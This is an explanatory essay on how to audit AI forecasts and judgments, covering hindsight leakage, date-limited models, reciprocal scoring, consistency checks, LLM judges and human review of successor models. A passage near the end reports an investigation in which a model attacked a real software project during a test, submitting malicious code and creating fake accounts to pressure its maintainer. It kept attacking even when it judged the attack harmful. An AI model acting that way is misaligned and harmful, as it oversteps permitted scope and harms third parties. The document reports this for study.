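The choice of forecasts can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveler couldn't know before 2040 that it was no. An auditor creates the same problem by collecting old forecasts with distant deadlines and keeping only those that already have an answer, because a forecast settled before its deadline is usually settled because the event has happened. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. The auditor can avoid it by using only questions that would have an answer by now whichever way they turned out.

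Search engines can also leak later information, because web pages change without getting a new date and today's rankings reflect what later became important. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, an association that began in January 2021. A developer's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit beforehand, but the model's release date is a safer limit.

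*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) prevented the search leak by using a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. For each of 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a model could read only what people had posted before a chosen date. The researchers also recorded the market price on that date as a measure of what human traders believed with the same public information. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in one case from 0.234 to 0.179.

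That improvement is probably larger than it would be on typical questions. The researchers kept only questions for which the archive contained strong evidence, and the program that selected them had access to the outcomes. They also set the forecast date to the day before each market closed, so the main results provide little evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

### Models trained only on old text

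A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before the event. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. They had the models classify 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's stock. When each year's headlines were classified by a model trained only on earlier text, a rating one standard deviation more favorable was associated with a return 0.28 percentage points higher the next day. When the model with the 2024 cutoff classified all the headlines, the difference was 0.33 percentage points.

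*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found that this advantage was only modest in a similar test, and concluded that its size depends on the model and the task. Hiding the names in a question may not remove the advantage. *HindsightBench* (2026), a method for detecting hindsight in decisions about the past, cites earlier work in which it remained after the names were hidden.

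Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalog notes, and a model that learns to answer questions from a modern model's examples can absorb modern knowledge from them. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) therefore built their model's example answers from the words of historical documents. They report that another model, with a cutoff of 1930, could say who was American president in 1936.

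These models are also much weaker than a good referee should be. The 1913 model answered 43% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports 4-billion-parameter models that perform almost as well as ordinary models of about that size, but models that small are still far behind the best ones. An auditor can therefore choose either a strong referee that may know the result or a weaker one that doesn't. Date-limited models are more useful for measuring hindsight contamination, as Yan and colleagues did, than for judging a leading model's forecasts.

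### Predicting another group's forecast

Backgammon analysts avoid waiting for results by playing out a position thousands of times. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying something similar in a strategy game, where they can load a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows. They need another method for real events, because nobody can replay a country's next decade.

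*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. A forecaster who expects that group to be careful and well informed should do best by giving an honest estimate of the truth.

To test this, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, including oil prices and Covid cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win only by random draw. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the random-draw group's mean. Lower numbers are better.

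| Basis of the prize | Error of the central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as rewarding accuracy on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. Both incentives clearly beat the random draw.

But forecasters can also agree on a bad answer. If three people all carelessly guess zero, their answers match perfectly, and none of them gains by changing only their own. Karger and colleagues argue that the method works if everyone knows that at least one participant always makes a serious effort.

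However, effort doesn't protect against a mistake that everyone makes. In August 2020, the researchers had two teams of top forecasters estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Their median forecast for total Covid deaths in 2020 was 280,000. The actual number was just under 379,000, around the 75th percentile of their forecasts. The close agreement on policies didn't indicate that the death toll would be so much higher than the median forecast.

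Language models could be especially prone to this because leading models often make the same errors, so one model can predict another's forecast well without being right. Humans and models have also been wrong together about AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year (one of seven famous mathematics problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis). One surprise doesn't prove that 5% was unreasonable, but Alexander describes underestimates of AI progress as a yearly pattern. Forecasters who predicted each other's 5% would have received excellent reciprocal scores.

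### Probabilities that contradict each other

An auditor can also find errors without a second opinion, because some combinations of probabilities are impossible. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

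Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a market that adjusts as people trade, and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *a* and its opposite the probability *b*, the score is

inconsistency = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

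Probabilities of 50% and 50% score zero, while 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold for failing the test. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but this pair scores about 0.057 because a difference of ten points matters more near 0% or 100%.

The researchers used ten kinds of check. One concerns conditional probabilities. If a party has a 50% chance of winning, and a tax cut has a 40% chance if it wins, then the chance of both must be 20%. They tested language models from 2024 on questions from forecasting platforms and on others generated from news articles. Once the outcomes were known, they compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that inconsistent models also made worse forecasts:

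| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well, but with ten checks and few models, its high correlation could be partly luck. The combined score did only a little better than an ordinary knowledge test, whose error rates correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the relationship may be due to better models doing better at both the checks and forecasting.

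Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to remove contradictions, but its forecasts became no more accurate and did no better on other kinds of consistency check. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several of these checks. A failed check shows that at least one of a set of forecasts is wrong, but not which one. Researchers have also applied consistency checks to chess programs and legal judgments.

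### Models and expert forecasters in 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, based on model results from October 2025. Its later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the benchmark compares improving systems with a fixed human score.

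In a more recent comparison from Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, their lead had been about 20 points. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy.

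None of this shows how well AI forecasts events many years away, because those questions haven't resolved yet. A successor's better average also doesn't show that its objections to particular forecasts are right.

### Corrections recorded before the outcome

An auditor could test those objections directly by recording them before anyone knows the outcomes:

1. The auditor collects the predecessor's forecasts of events that are still undecided.
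2. The successor gives its own probability for each event, and the auditor publishes these corrections with a date.
3. The predecessor receives the same up-to-date information as the successor and forecasts again.
4. When the outcomes arrive, the auditor compares the Brier scores of all three sets of forecasts.

The outcomes don't exist when the successor answers, so hindsight can't contaminate its answers. The third step matters because a successor in 2026 also knows two years of news that a predecessor in 2024 didn't. If the predecessor improves just as much with that news, the original forecasts were out of date, not badly reasoned. The auditor should also try a simple rule, such as moving every forecast slightly towards 50%. If the predecessor was overconfident, this rule would improve its forecasts without any judgment by the successor.

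ForecastBench already does something similar, with a market price in place of the predecessor's forecast. Forecasters receive the price and submit their own probability before the outcome is known. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed the 527 forecasters tested by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none beat it by more than chance could explain after allowing for the number of tests.

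*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion about leading models in 25 rounds of the benchmark. It estimates that superforecasters added far more information, but based on only one round of human forecasts. A market price combines the views of many traders, so it is probably harder to improve than one older model's forecast. The results still show that a capable forecaster can make good forecasts worse by changing them.

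For longer forecasts, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have published a suitable set of 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. If the questions were independent, 900 would be enough to detect a correction that removes ten-point errors, but not one that removes five-point errors. Many of the questions probably depend on the same elections and economic conditions, so even a ten-point improvement could be hard to confirm.

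## Judgments that no outcome settles

Some judgments can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast for 2028 eventually can. If a court refuses bail because a suspect might commit another crime, nobody will learn whether the suspect would have. A policy trade-off or a moral assessment may have no outcome to wait for. A newer model can still give a different answer from an older one on such questions, but no outcome can show that the newer model's judgment is better.

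### What could make a newer model the better judge

A model that makes fewer mistakes in mathematics, programming and factual questions about the law will plausibly also make fewer in the parts of a difficult ruling that depend on facts and logic. But its advantage may not extend to every question. Even in chess, Leela made fewer mistakes than Stockfish across 17 endings but far more in one of them. A legal or moral question may differ from the tested ones much more than one chess ending differs from another.

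A second standard is agreement with experts who have discussed the case. Discussion matters because first impressions can be poor. Many professionals, for example, praised Lee Sedol's move 78 before they had examined the best reply. But this standard can't show that a judge is better than the experts, because every disagreement with them counts as a mistake.

It is also hard to apply to successive models. *EuroExec* (2026), which had human experts grade models' answers to open-ended business decisions, warns that a different group of graders would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. If one group grades the predecessor and another grades the successor two years later, part of the difference between the scores may come from the graders. Having the new group regrade the old answers would remove this problem, at extra cost.

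Predictions about related matters provide a third kind of evidence. Someone who judges a housing policy has to estimate how many homes it will produce, and evaluators can check that number if the policy goes ahead. A model with a good record on such estimates deserves more trust on the factual questions. The record is little help in deciding how much weight to give tenants' interests compared with owners'. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards judges for predicting what other judges will decide, doesn't solve this either, because it can reward a mistake that everyone makes.

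The remaining candidate is coherence, which has the advantage that people can test it without knowing any of the right answers.

### Looking for contradictions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to test models whose decisions people can't grade. They adapted a method from software engineering, in which testers check whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program. Each check has the form:

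if the inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … are related in a certain way, then the correct answers *y*₁, *y*₂, … must also be related in a certain way

In chess, for example, a position without pawns or castling has the same value when the board is rotated. The researchers applied four such rules to Leela with a search of 400 nodes. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount on Leela's scale from −1 to +1:

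| Change that shouldn't affect the evaluation | Positions | Difference above 0.25 (%) | Difference above 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.01 | <0.01 |

In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force mate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish also failed some of the checks.

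The forecasting test used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. One question asked for the men's 100-meter world record in several future years. A record can only stay the same or get faster, but the models sometimes predicted that it would become slower. The next table gives the percentage of strong violations for each check. In the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together:

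| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0 | 16.0 | – |
| Conditional probabilities fit together (Bayes' rule) | 68.6 | 58.8 | 68.6 |

The last row looks worst partly because its threshold was stricter. A mismatch of 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while the first two rows required 20 points. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on every check, but the special instruction improved only the check it was designed for. The increases in the other two rows amount to five questions each, so they may be due to chance.

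For the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records. The researchers then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, which in one case included an additional crime.

A second legal test used a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while only 7% changed in the other direction.

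Paleka's later work with Sudhir and others, which introduced the trading-based score for forecasters, extended these checks to questions whose outcomes became known.

### Why passing the checks proves little

When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but, as with forecasts, the contradiction doesn't show which. The model could also decide wrongly far more often than the 5% failure rate in the bail test.

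Passing these checks doesn't show that judgments are right, because wrong answers can also be consistent with each other. A program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass all four chess checks, and a judge who refused bail to everyone would pass the bail check. Fluri and colleagues therefore warn against fully trusting a future model just because it passes.

The proof also depends on the rule behind the check being right. Hardly anyone thinks that an additional crime should help a suspect get bail. But suppose a check requires the same sentence for two thieves, one of whom stole to feed a child. A judge who fails it may believe that motive matters. Many of the most interesting rules about moral questions are disputed in this way, so a failure may only show that the judge rejects the rule.

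Checking for coherence can give grounds to reject a judge, or to trust it less than one that contradicts itself less often, but it can't show which of two coherent judges is right when they disagree.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

To estimate how often a model's answers are good, someone has to supply trusted verdicts, or labels. Experts are expensive, so developers often have a language model judge a large number of answers and use a small number of expert labels to correct its bias. The simplest version of this correction is

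estimated score = judge's average score on all answers + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the labeled answers

If a judge accepts 80% of the answers, and experts accept 6 percentage points more of the labeled ones than the judge does, the estimate is that experts would accept 86% of all the answers.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how many expert labels a judge's verdicts can save. In their setting, every answer is either good or bad, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. Their main theorem shows that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers are good, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts.

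The proof has two main parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no method beats a weighted version of the correction above. With unlimited judge verdicts, that method needs

labels with the judge = labels without the judge × (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The second part shows that *ρ*² can't exceed ½ if the judge is no more accurate than the model.

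A case with equal accuracy helps to explain why. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model does, and the savings depend on where the judge's mistakes fall:

| The judge's mistakes | *ρ*² | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts every bad answer | 0 | 1,000 |
| It accepts half the bad answers and rejects as many good ones | 0.20 | 802 |
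| It rejects every bad answer and as many good ones | 0.44 | 556 |

In the first row, the judge accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information despite being 90% accurate. In the last row, it catches every bad answer, but half of the answers it rejects are good. As the accuracy of both models approaches 100%, this best case approaches 500 labels, the limit in the theorem.

Real judges usually saved less. On a multiple-choice knowledge test and a test of chatbot answers, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

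Without expert labels, a weaker judge can even reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's, so the judge marks it wrong and gives A 95 points and B 90.

A clearly stronger judge can reduce the number of labels needed much further. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the theoretical limit falls from 500 labels to 125. In the example with 90% good answers, the best such judge would reduce the number needed to 222. Dorner and colleagues also note that the limit of one half doesn't apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

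Knowing more about the judge may also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance in the calculation. If an evaluator already has reliable limits on those rates, the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. But evidence for the limits normally has to come from labeled answers as well.

A successor that checks its predecessor should have the advantage of being the stronger judge, but nobody has established that it is more accurate on questions without known answers. Experts can supply labels for these questions, but the method then estimates how often experts would approve of an answer, including when they would be wrong.

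### What a verdict reveals about a model's values

An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives a reason to be cautious about trusting a successor's moral judgments just because its answers to moral questions seem thoughtful. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

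Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four additions, when asked separately, the model began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the permitted scope. Even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 replays.

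Six of the seven tested models often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question's wording, and the gap was clear in just three models when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. The researchers suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

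A model's verdict is therefore weak evidence of the values that guide its actions. The verdict may still be correct, as it was in these replays, where the models judged the attack harmful. An auditor can use a successor's arguments about an old decision without assuming that the successor would act on them.

### Correcting a mistake or changing the values

When a successor rejects its predecessor's decision, it may have found a mistake, or it may be applying different values. Take a proposed speed limit that would cost drivers 2 million hours a year. The predecessor estimates that it would prevent 10 deaths a year and treats each death prevented as worth 300,000 hours of driving time. Two possible successors both reject the proposal:

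| Model | Deaths prevented | Hours per death prevented | Benefit in hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 10 | 300,000 | 3.0 million | Adopt |
| Successor with a new estimate | 4 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | Reject |
| Successor with new values | 10 | 100,000 | 1.0 million | Reject |

The first successor may have corrected an error, and accident data from similar roads could help confirm this, but no such data could show that the second is right. Both successors are perfectly coherent, and someone who saw only their decisions could not tell them apart.

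An auditor can separate the two cases by stating the number of deaths in the question and varying it. The predecessor and the first successor would start to favor the speed limit at 7 deaths, because 7 × 300,000 is more than 2 million. The second successor would not favor it until the number passed 20. This test doesn't depend on the models' explanations of their values, but it measures their answers, not their conduct.

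Real disagreements are often harder to classify. Suppose the predecessor claims to value all lives equally but gives less weight to deaths on rural roads. A successor that removes the difference changes a weight, but the predecessor's own principle supports the change, so it is reasonable to call it a correction. If the predecessor had openly held that rural deaths matter less, the successor would be replacing that principle. Many people would call this moral progress, and they may be right, but they would be relying on their own moral judgment rather than on the successor's greater strength.

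### The case for human review

A successor's disagreement is a good reason to review a decision, but like a failed consistency check, it shows at most that one of the two answers is wrong. Treating the successor's answer as final would require evidence that the successor is the better judge of that kind of question, and none of the four standards fully provides that evidence.

Changes of values also raise a problem of authority. If a parliament has approved a system that values a prevented death at 300,000 hours, a software update shouldn't lower the figure to 100,000 without anyone deciding that it should. This holds even if the new model is more intelligent in every measurable way.

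Human reviewers can confirm a mistake without having to find it themselves. This matters because they may be worse judges than the successor, just as chess players who overrule a modern engine are usually wrong. Dozens of experts had missed the error in the checkers proof of 1900, but Don Lafferty saw it once Chinook had found that the position was a draw. Similarly, a successor can identify a misread statute or an overlooked study, and a lawyer or scientist can confirm it.

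This works less well when the successor can't give a reason that people can check, as with a Go program's prediction of how a position will develop over the next hundred moves. The program's record of wins still justifies deferring to it. A model that judges bail decisions has no comparable record, so people should give much less weight to an unexplained disagreement.

Review also takes time, and leaving the old decision in place while people deliberate can do harm. A suspect whom the predecessor wrongly kept in jail stays there until someone acts. Reviewers should start with the cases where a delay would do the most harm. They can also save effort by first asking the successor the same question several times. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge's probability of preferring one answer to the other was between 20% and 80% for 43% of the pairs. Many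 disagreements with such a judge would disappear if someone asked it again.

The reviewers should see both models' arguments without knowing which model is newer, so that they don't defer to it. They should also review a random sample of cases where the models agree, since the two may share errors. For each decision they overturn, they can record whether the cause was a wrong fact, a misapplied rule or a different weighting of interests. If the newer model is right in 95 of 100 disputes about facts, later reviewers could check such disputes more lightly, but that record would be no reason to accept the model's weighting of interests.
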